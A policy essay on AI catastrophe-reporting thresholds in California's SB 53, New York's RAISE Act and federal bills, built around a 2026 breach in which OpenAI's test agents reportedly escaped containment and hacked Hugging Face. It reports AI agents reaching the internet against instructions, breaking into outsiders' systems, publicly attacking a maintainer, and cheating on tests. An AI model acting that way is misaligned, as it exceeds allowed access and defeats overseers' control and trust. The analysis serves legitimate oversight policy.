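Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. He may be right, but SB 1047 also covered a harmless incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under either bill, OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach did that.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake and said that people in national security plan for attacks before they happen. New York's law will have the same gap because it copies California's four categories. On September 3, Wiener, Bores and other lawmakers called on frontier companies to slow AI development. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack.

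OpenAI opposed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) describes two requests, neither of which would change the law's threshold of 50 casualties. The first is that developers monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, while they are still training and testing them. The second is that the law require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

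OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask. It had already paid for much of this work, which it said had come at great cost and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a regulatory "moat" that protects large companies from smaller competitors. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had itself used the argument about small companies a year earlier, when it asked Newsom for fewer state rules.

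The November Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treated sorting that information as a separate problem. Snow had told the August hearing that his office was reviewing SB 53's thresholds and would work with the Legislature on any needed changes.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to report any event that caused 10 or more deaths or $100 million in damage, any model that sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring, and any loss-of-control scenario, even without casualties. The bill covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging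 Face breach as a reason for the bill, but the breach began in a structured test, so the bill would probably exempt it. The draft dates from July 13, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intrusion.

### Whether the problem is the figure or the triggers

These events may suggest that even a threshold of 50 casualties is too high to catch precursors. Arnold and Llerena call it an exceptionally high bar for a basic, low-cost reporting duty. Gomez and colleagues describe a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to some of 10,000 users but falls well below both the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds. A lower threshold could cover such cases.

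Lowering the thresholds would have done little about the incidents of 2026. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would not have met even a threshold of one casualty. It might have met a low enough threshold for financial damage, because investigating and repairing a break-in costs money. But that cost depends as much on how good the victim's security was as on how dangerous the AI agent was.

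The other reading is that the fault lies in the reporting triggers, and that the figure was never meant to catch precursors after they happen. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill used 50 deaths or $1 billion to define the risks that companies had to explain how they would manage, and that incident reporting was a separate mechanism. The AI Kill Switch Act also supports this reading. Its thresholds are lower than California's, at 10 deaths and $100 million in damage, but it would still probably miss the breach because of how it treats tests.

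The second reading is mostly right, but the figure of 50 has some effect on the deception clause, the one trigger that requires no injury. That clause depends on "catastrophic risk", a term whose definition includes the figure. If California lowered its figures to one casualty and $1 million, it would be much easier to argue that the Hugging Face breach demonstrated an increased risk of that much harm. The argument would be nearly hopeless if the state raised them to 10,000 casualties and $100 billion.

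Changing the figure would be a roundabout way to fix that trigger, though, because it would also change everything that companies have to plan for. The Legislature could instead delete the condition about increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest to meet and was not in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. Under that draft, OpenAI could still have argued about whether its agents used deception and whether the test was designed to elicit it.

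The incidents provide less evidence about the planning duties. A low threshold does bring unsupervised cyberattacks into a company's risk assessments, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to carry out such attacks, but that testing itself went wrong. If a law requires companies to assess more risks, they will run a greater number of dangerous tests, and a badly contained test can cause the kind of event it was meant to help prevent. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the lesson was to test more safely, not to test less. That is reasonable, but a law with broad planning duties should then also regulate how companies contain their tests.

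### What the public learned without a legal duty

One argument that the reporting triggers are good enough is that the public learned of OpenAI's role anyway. The company announced it one day after connecting its agents to the breach. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until about August 4 to tell the state.

The announcement also contained far more than the law would have required. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. The state would also have kept a mandatory report confidential, since SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that OpenAI's promised detailed review would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53. Anthropic checked its own logs because OpenAI went public,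 and found three more cases.

But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI was not freely choosing whether to disclose. Incidents that no victim noticed and reported publicly are a better test of voluntary disclosure, and the record on those is much worse. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not tell the public about it until after the breach. A news agency revealed the hijacking of the German website about four months after it happened.

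A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what outsiders may examine. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among the experts who called in July for much more detail. OpenAI then gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to its records. According to Mission Local, the investigators could look at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. They could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but say little about why the company had missed the warning in May.

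Voluntary reports don't show how common these incidents are. In July, KQED observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a failure to contain a model, and that others, including Meta, might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. By August 10, Meta had disclosed one. Arnold and Llerena write that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so disclosure can put them at a competitive disadvantage. A legal duty to report would reduce that disadvantage by applying to everyone.

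An earlier report might not have prevented the breach. If California had required developers to report any agent that got onto the internet against its instructions, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by June 15, more than three weeks before the attack began, even if its team had made the discovery as late as May 31. But someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have had to recognize the report's importance when managers at OpenAI, with much more information, did not. The warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed in a similar way. Still, writing a formal report would have forced someone at OpenAI to ask what the agents were doing, and that alone might have brought the problem to the right managers.

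### Triggers based on what the model did

Other rules have triggers that do not depend on casualties. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new kind of influenza in humans. In April 2026, before the OpenAI breach, Gomez and colleagues applied the same idea to AI. They designed their method to decide which incidents need international attention, but a state could adapt it for reporting.

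An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, as some laws exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate the incident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
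5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The method leads to a decision to escalate the incident, send a milder alert, or discard it. When Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten documented cases, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One alert concerned an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens, which security researchers had found. The exposure had done little harm, but a criminal who found the database first could have done a great deal.

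They also criticize SB 53 for requiring most reports only after harm has occurred, but they quote the broader definition of weight theft that applies to whistleblowers.

The Hugging Face breach would probably meet the third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents by most ordinary meanings of the phrase. But "control" would still need a definition, since careful assessors might disagree about whether OpenAI had lost it. In one of the ten test cases, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classed this case under loss of control but gave it only an alert.

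The fourth criterion is particularly useful for the events of 2026. SB 53 applies its threshold to each incident separately, so four or five small break-ins all fall below it. Together, they show companies repeatedly running hacking tests that could reach the real internet. A regulator could have noticed that pattern only with reports from all of the companies.

Grouping does not work for harms that never stop. For those, Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do with fraud, which is to expect a certain amount and investigate when losses rise above an agreed level. A developer might similarly report a sharp rise in the share of its agents that try to leave their test environments, but nobody has agreed on what share is normal.

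In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. The case would be a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant company to improve its security.

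Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help someone without hacking expertise to attack the power grid. It then discovers that the model has been coaching such a person on how to attack a substation. The company has to report this because the claim now looks false, even if no one lost power, and its staff don't have to estimate how many people might have died.

As written, Ortega's proposal would have missed the Hugging Face breach because it covers only systems released to the public. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. If OpenAI had promised that its test environment would keep agents off the internet, the discovery in late May would have contradicted that promise and started the 24-hour clock six weeks before the attack.

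The obvious way for a developer to avoid reporting under this scheme is to claim very little in its case. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case in advance and require certain broad claims, such as that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal does not settle how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. California already has part of what the proposal needs, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The state could require a report whenever an event shows that a safeguard described in a framework has failed.

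### Counting expected deaths

A law could also keep a casualty figure but apply it to expected harm, meaning the number of deaths an event could have caused multiplied by the chance that it would have caused them. Suppose an agent enters a hospital network and leaves without doing damage, and analysts estimate a 1 percent chance that the same intrusion would have killed 5,000 people. The expected harm is

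0.01 × 5,000 = 50 deaths

Nobody died, but under an expected-harm threshold the event counts the same as an accident that was certain to kill 50 people. Such a threshold can therefore cover near misses, which a count of actual casualties cannot.

| Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 50 |
| 1 in 164 million | 8.2 billion (everyone) | 50 |

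The last row is a serious problem because nobody can estimate a probability as small as one in 164 million for an AI disaster, and a worried analyst could assign at least that probability to almost any misbehavior by a capable agent. Under a threshold of 50 expected deaths, a company would then have to report practically everything. A law could exclude chances below, say, one in 10,000, but it would then require a report on the hospital intrusion and not on a one in 20,000 chance of extinction, which is 410,000 expected deaths.

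Estimates of expected harm are unreliable even for ordinary disasters. If one analyst puts the chance of 5,000 deaths at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent, the expected toll is 50 deaths or 0.5, and only the first estimate leads to a report. The developer would usually make the estimate and would have a reason to prefer the lower number. Expected harm is more useful after a report has arrived, when officials have to decide which of several incidents to investigate first.

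### How the alternatives compare

A much simpler trigger would have covered most of the known cases. A law could require a company to report whenever one of its AI agents enters someone else's computer system without permission, even during a test. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Reporting rule | Forbidden internet access, late May | Hugging Face breach, July | Anthropic's three cases |
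|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Probably not | Arguably not | Probably not |
| SB 53 with a figure of one casualty | Probably not | Somewhat more likely | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Probably exempt as a test | Probably exempt as tests |
| Criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Perhaps an alert for a near miss | Escalate, if this is loss of control | Probably at least an alert |
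| Ortega's proposal as written | No | No | No |
| Same proposal, extended to internal use | Yes, if the company had claimed its tests were contained | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Unauthorized entry to an outsider's system | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are judgment calls, especially for the events of late May, about which OpenAI has published less.

The wording of a trigger without casualties heavily affects whether it would overwhelm a small state office with reports, a common objection to such triggers. Anthropic found three unauthorized entries into outsiders' systems in about 141,000 test logs, so a rule covering such entries would have produced three reports from that review. A rule covering any deceptive or disobedient behavior could produce thousands, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Arnold and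 Llerena suggest brief or periodic reports for a wide range of incidents and detailed ones for the most serious. They would also let a state agency adjust the list of reportable incidents by regulation, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine the next.

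## Whether regulators given a low threshold expand their mission

An agency that can add to a list of reportable AI incidents can respond quickly to new dangers, but it can also add incidents that have little to do with catastrophe. Critics of California's AI bills have warned about this mission creep since 2024. Their argument is more specific than the usual complaint that governments like to regulate, and it relies less on the casualty figure than one might expect.

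### An office with too little to do

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made the fullest case in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was writing about SB 1047, which at that stage would have created a state regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Ball assumed that over 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the incomes of well-organized groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups could pressure regulators.

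He then asked readers to imagine working at the Division. The FBI would take over much of the work if terrorists were attacking cities with AI's help, and otherwise the staff would have little to do except file companies' safety paperwork. In his scenario, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose students, and the teachers' unions want something done. The Division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents are using, and it has a budget to protect. So the staff look again at a developer's safety paperwork, decide that its assurances are too confident, and demand internal records or go to court. In the next session, legislators reward the Division with more staff and wider powers.

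The argument is hard to dismiss because it applies even if the original law is modest and well written. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did "remarkably little", but Ball was worried about what a modest law would become.

Ball also pointed to features of the bill that would make expansion easier. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he noted that fees and fines from developers would fund the Division, which could also change the threshold for which models it regulated. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, a reply to a blogger who had defended the bill, he argued that federal and state agencies had spent two decades stretching existing laws "to [their] breaking point", and that officials of both parties use their discretion politically.

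Some people attribute the same warning to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published an email from Ball on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in April 2024. But Ball makes different objections in that email, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He argues mainly that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general-purpose tool, and that the bill would make it nearly impossible to release the most advanced models openly.

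One reader of Ball's essay replied that minimal regulation might prevent something worse. If no agency existed when a scandal broke, the reader argued, politicians would panic and write a broader law that was subject to the same pressures. Another reader thought that technology companies could lobby the Division to do nothing. California's legislators later removed the Division from SB 1047 before passing it, so critics had won one of their main points before Newsom vetoed the bill.

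Critics later made versions of this charge against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, and that OpenAI had warned of a "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. In 1972 the state's supreme court ruled that it also covered private projects that need a permit, and opponents of new housing have used it ever since. In 2023 an appeals court held that a university had to consider noise from student tenants, though the Legislature soon overruled that decision.

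CEQA is probably the critics' best example of an expanding mission, but its scope grew because "environment" is a broad word and because residents can sue. SB 53 has a much narrower list of harms, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

The critics' other complaints also concern vague standards. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that an early version of the act left officials to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The same think tank later credited SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope. Ball also softened, and Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quotes him as calling SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated". None of these critics objects that the casualty figure is too low.

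### Three ways a law can grow

Legislators can expand a law like SB 53 by lowering its threshold, covering more kinds of harm, or requiring permission instead of disclosure. A low threshold affects each kind of expansion differently.

SB 53's threshold of 50 people leaves less room for further reductions than a threshold of a million would. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, does use lower figures of 10 deaths and $100 million, but it is a separate bill. Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 would still cover only harm from weapons, unsupervised crimes and models that evade control.

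A stronger argument for the critics would be that a low threshold makes the kinds of harm a law leaves out look like omissions. Many ordinary accidents kill or injure more than 50 people, including train crashes, factory fires and bad batches of medicine. If faulty AI software caused a train crash with 60 victims, legislators might ask why the state's law on AI catastrophes covered a cyberattack with 51 injuries but not the crash. If the threshold were a million deaths, nobody would expect the law to cover a train crash.

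A low threshold would also make a permission requirement much more burdensome. Suppose a state banned the release of any model that posed a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe meant a million deaths, most companies could argue that their models were safe enough. If it meant 51 injuries, a good coding model might be banned because someone could leave it running unattended, attacking a hospital's computers. But companies would therefore fight the ban harder, so it isn't clear that a low threshold makes a permission requirement more likely.

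Some critics thought SB 1047 had already gone that far. R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* described a system of "requiring permission from the state at every turn". Ball's essay is more careful on this point and notes that the Division would have had no authority to approve models.

His story about idle staff is an argument against a high threshold, because fewer incidents would qualify and the staff would have more time for other projects. The difference may be small in practice. Expert forecasts in the 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey implied roughly one AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage every 25 years. An office that dealt only with such disasters would be idle for decades under either threshold. Its regular work would be reading companies' risk assessments, and a low threshold would give it more of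 them to read.

### What legislators changed

The drafting of SB 53 is a small test of whether lowering a threshold coincides with expansion elsewhere in the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in July 2025 and again in September 2025.

| | Summer 2025 drafts | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
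| Cyberattacks covered | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

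Legislators halved the figure but narrowed or weakened almost everything else in the bill. They also barred cities and counties from adding their own rules. One bill isn't enough to establish a general pattern, and these changes came before the law took effect, when companies had the most influence over it. But they show that legislators can lower the figure without making the duties stricter.

New York went through much the same process. The original RAISE Act would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to replace the whole text with SB 53's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, confirm that the final law dropped the deployment ban, the broader incident reporting and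 the higher fines. The casualty figure fell here as well, from the 100 listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) to California's 50 in the amended act.

California officials have little power to expand SB 53 on their own. The text in AGORA lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's reporting duties. Under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology reviews each year who is covered, but not the casualty and damage figures, and it can only recommend changes. The Legislature would have to vote on any change.

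The Legislature left open the possibility of covering more companies. It wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If computing gets cheaper, the law could cover many more companies than it does now without any change to its casualty figure.

New York is closer to what Ball feared. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the RAISE Act creates an AI governance office, DIGIT, which will receive companies' reports and can create new transparency requirements by regulation. California gave the equivalent work to existing agencies. DIGIT's staff will specialize in digital technology, and they could keep adding to what companies must report without a new vote, but they could not use that power to stop a company from releasing a model. Phillips-Robins and Singer also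 point out that neither state's law explains how officials should analyze the reports. Staff whose task is vague might try to expand it, or they might do very little.

So far, California officials have read SB 53 narrowly. An agency trying to expand its mission could have argued that the deception clause covered the Hugging Face breach, but the Office of Emergency Services did not. If Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the hack led to a case under SB 53, that would be the first sign of officials stretching the law. But less than a year of enforcement is weak evidence about a process that Ball expected to take 10 to 20 years.

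Most of the pressure to expand has come from outside the agencies, and it concerns companies' duties and what triggers them. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in its own model has no duty to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because a large developer must follow its own published framework, which has to describe how it reduces such risks. But the company writes the framework, so the group's main point holds. Even OpenAI asked for stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach.

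Proposals in Congress follow the same pattern. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from July 2026 would require developers to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which largely keeps the states' definition of catastrophic risk but allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give a federal AI testing center $100 million a year and what the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls a "quasi-regulatory role". Passing it would greatly expand AI regulation without changing the figure of 50.

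### Secret searches and terrorism insurance

AI laws are too new to show what happens over decades, but two American laws about terrorism are old enough.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 213 lets federal agents search a home or office secretly and tell the occupant later, if a judge agrees that immediate notice could have harmful results. Congress later required the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish statistics on these delayed-notice warrants, and the totals include requests to extend the delay.

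| Fiscal year | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 |

Requests for secret searches in drug cases tripled in three years, and by 2013 terrorism accounted for less than half a percent of all requests. Section 213 applied to evidence of any federal crime and never mentioned terrorism, so agents were using a power Congress had granted from the start. Some courts had already allowed secret searches in drug cases before 2001. Many people regard the use of section 213 in drug cases as a classic case of mission creep, which is a fair description of the difference between how politicians presented the law and how agents used it.

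The section also had no severity threshold, so a low figure cannot explain the growth. The better lesson for AI laws is to look for text that is already broader than its purpose. SB 53 covers an incident in which a model evades the control of its user and causes more than $1 billion in property loss. If an AI agent ignored its user's limits and lost a company that much in currency trades, the incident might qualify, although it would have little to do with human extinction. Officials could pursue such cases without amending the statute.

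The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 does set a low threshold. It commits the federal government to share insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack, but only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. The secretary may not certify an attack unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million, 1/200 of SB 53's damage threshold.

As of its 2024 report to Congress, the Treasury had never certified an attack under the program. It did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260, or the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016, which killed 49. Much of the cost of such attacks is medical, and the program does not cover health insurance.

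Congress has changed the terrorism insurance program several times and mostly raised its figures. It kept the $5 million minimum but added a separate trigger for federal payments, which it raised from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million by 2020. In 2007 it also widened the kinds of attack covered by dropping the original act's requirement that the attacker be working for a foreign person or interest. The Treasury itself made a smaller extension in 2016 by issuing guidance that the program included certain cyber insurance policies.

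This is good evidence that a low threshold can go unused for two decades. It is weaker evidence about AI regulators, who have different incentives. A Treasury secretary who certifies an attack may have to spend public money, whereas an AI regulator who declares an incident may gain publicity and a larger budget.

### When a wider law is a better one

Suppose California amended SB 53 to make companies report any AI agent that broke into an outsider's computers. Ball's supporters could call this mission creep, while people who worry about catastrophe could say the state had learned from the Hugging Face breach. It helps to have a way to decide between these interpretations.

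A reasonable test is whether the change would be worth making solely to reduce the harm the law was written to prevent. If so, the state is learning. If the change makes sense only because it also serves some other goal, the law is drifting from its purpose.

| Change to SB 53 | Would it be worth making just to prevent catastrophes? |
|---|---|
| Report loss of control even if nobody is hurt | Yes, because it reveals failures that could end much worse |
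| Report break-ins by AI agents | Probably, if the reports are short |
| Cover train crashes caused by ordinary software faults | Mostly no, though such crashes may deserve a law of their own |
| Check whether AI tutors follow the state curriculum | No |
| Lower the figure from 50 people to 5 | Doubtful, because the most useful precursors often hurt nobody |

Whether the mission has expanded depends on which purpose one starts from. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction. Someone who cares only about extinction might therefore say the law was too broad from the start because it covers billion-dollar thefts. The Legislature's written purpose is the better standard for judging later amendments, because anyone can check it.

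A determined official can also connect almost anything to catastrophe. During the SB 1047 debate, one critic imagined a governor who sees a fake political image online and asks the attorney general to shut down the model that made it, on the grounds that nothing could be more catastrophic for democracy. A defender of the bill replied that no court would accept this. The critic answered that the matter might never reach court, because official guidance could frighten companies into censoring their models.

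That worry was more plausible under SB 1047, whose list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security", than it would be under SB 53, which has no such clause. To guard against the same kind of reasoning in future amendments, legislators could ask supporters to explain step by step how the newly covered event could lead to the original harm. Supporters could also be asked to cite an incident or test in which at least some of those steps happened. The Hugging Face breach would easily meet that standard, but the fake image would not.

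### Keeping a law to its purpose

A closed list of harms is probably the most useful safeguard, because it works even when officials want to expand their mission. SB 53's list has three kinds of conduct and no general category. If section 213 had listed only terrorism offenses, agents could not have used it to search for drugs. But a closed list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, so legislators have to be willing to amend it.

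California also requires a legislative vote before the law can cover more developers or more harms. This makes it hard for an agency to expand its mission quietly, but it also slows useful corrections. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed inflexibility among SB 53's faults, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of its accident criteria took two decades and changed nothing. Legislators could let an agency add technical events to the list of reportable incidents, since an unnecessary report is a fairly small burden on a company, but still require a vote on any new power to fine companies or block a release.

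A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, which forces them to reconsider it. Congress put one on several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, but not on section 213, which allows secret searches. In 2013 the public learned that the government had used one of the expiring powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and when that power was due to expire in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The terrorism insurance program also has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it four times, twice raising the losses required before the government pays.

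SB 53 has no sunset clause. Adding one to the whole law would be risky, because the law could lapse during a political dispute just as AI systems were becoming more dangerous. The insurance program did lapse for 12 days in January 2015. California could instead put an expiry date on each new power it adds after an incident and keep the basic reporting duties permanent.

Public statistics also help. People know about the drug searches because Congress made the courts count them by type of crime. SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to sort the incidents in its yearly summary by the four statutory categories, or to explain how officials used the information. With those two additions, voters could see whether the office was spending its time on escaped AI agents or on trivial matters such as homework.

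## Whether low figures weaken the word "catastrophe"

Laws in three US states call 51 serious injuries from one AI incident a catastrophe. Scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe often mean the end of civilization. If people took the word's meaning from the law, they might think the scientists were warning about a bad accident, and worry less than they should. That would require journalists and officials to adopt the legal meaning, the legal meaning to replace the more severe one, and people to react less to warnings as a result.

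People mostly raise this worry about AI law in passing, and detailed arguments for it are hard to find. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post about the bill that Newsom vetoed, comes fairly close. It suggests that legislators might raise the bill's threshold for hazardous capabilities, and mentions a gap between that threshold and models of catastrophic risk. But it discusses which AI models the law should cover, not how the public will understand the word "catastrophe".

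### A word that never had a fixed size

Different professions used "catastrophe" for very different levels of harm long before California used the word. The US Defense Department's 2012 system safety standard rates a hazard as catastrophic if it could kill one person or cost $10 million. Property Claim Services, which tracks disasters for American insurers, uses the word for events with at least $25 million in insured property losses. AI companies have used it for much larger harms. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework used similar figures but called harm on that scale "severe harm".

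| Source | Term | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department standard, 2012 | Catastrophic | One death | $10 million |
| Property Claim Services | Catastrophe | None required | $25 million |
| SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Catastrophic | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
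| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Severe | Thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's "severe" harm is far worse than California's "catastrophic" harm, and researchers who study global catastrophes use an even higher threshold. Engineers and insurers have applied the word to small disasters for decades, and this hasn't obviously weakened it when it is used for nuclear war. That is mildly reassuring, but frontier AI laws get a lot of news coverage, while few people read military standards or insurance bulletins.

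### What psychologists have found

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), by the psychologist David Levari and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments on how people stretch a category. In one, participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually cut the share of blue dots from half to 6 percent, and those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to be consistent stopped it.

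Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common instead, participants grew stricter about what counted as blue. The samples were fairly small, but the effect appeared in several different tasks.

These results suggest that people may stretch the term "AI catastrophe" even if no statute encourages it. As long as deadly AI accidents are rare, someone watching for a catastrophe may start to apply the word to smaller events. A fixed statutory number could slow this, because officials could cite it to explain why an incident with three injuries does not qualify. If deadly accidents became common, people might stop calling an accident with 60 deaths a catastrophe, whatever the law said. But the participants had no written definition of blue, so the experiments do not show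 how a statutory number would affect people's judgments.

A survey about saving birds is more relevant to whether the size of the number matters. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at Atlanta-area malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by only a tenth.

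One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the image makes them feel. If they judge AI disasters the same way, they may be about as alarmed whether the law sets its threshold at 50 casualties or 5,000. But a warning about a billion deaths might also alarm them only slightly more than one about a few thousand, and no choice of legal threshold would fix that.

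The bird study has well-known weaknesses. Exxon funded it while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. Respondents were also told that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the population, so some may reasonably have treated all three numbers as small.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports a survey of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in the same order. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or that between 80 percent dead and extinction.

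Only about 23 percent of people in the main experiment's basic condition chose the second difference, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad. The share rose to about 44 percent when the question was about zebras instead of humans, to about half when people were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77 percent when survivors of the smaller catastrophe could go on to build a very good future. Most people seem to have focused on the immediate deaths unless something drew their attention to what extinction would prevent.

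Years before SB 53 existed, people were therefore already missing much of what makes extinction different. Explaining that nobody recovers from extinction would probably help the public understand the difference more than defending the word "catastrophe" would. However, the study compared extinction with the deaths of billions, not with an accident that injures 51 people, and presumably almost everyone can see that extinction is much worse than such an accident.

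### Concept creep

In 2016 the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam named the gradual widening of concepts of harm "concept creep". A concept creeps outward when people apply it to new kinds of things, as when "bullying" spread from the playground to the office, and downward when they apply it to milder cases. The trivialization argument is a prediction of downward creep. Extending an AI catastrophe law to ordinary software faults would instead be outward creep, and a form of mission creep.

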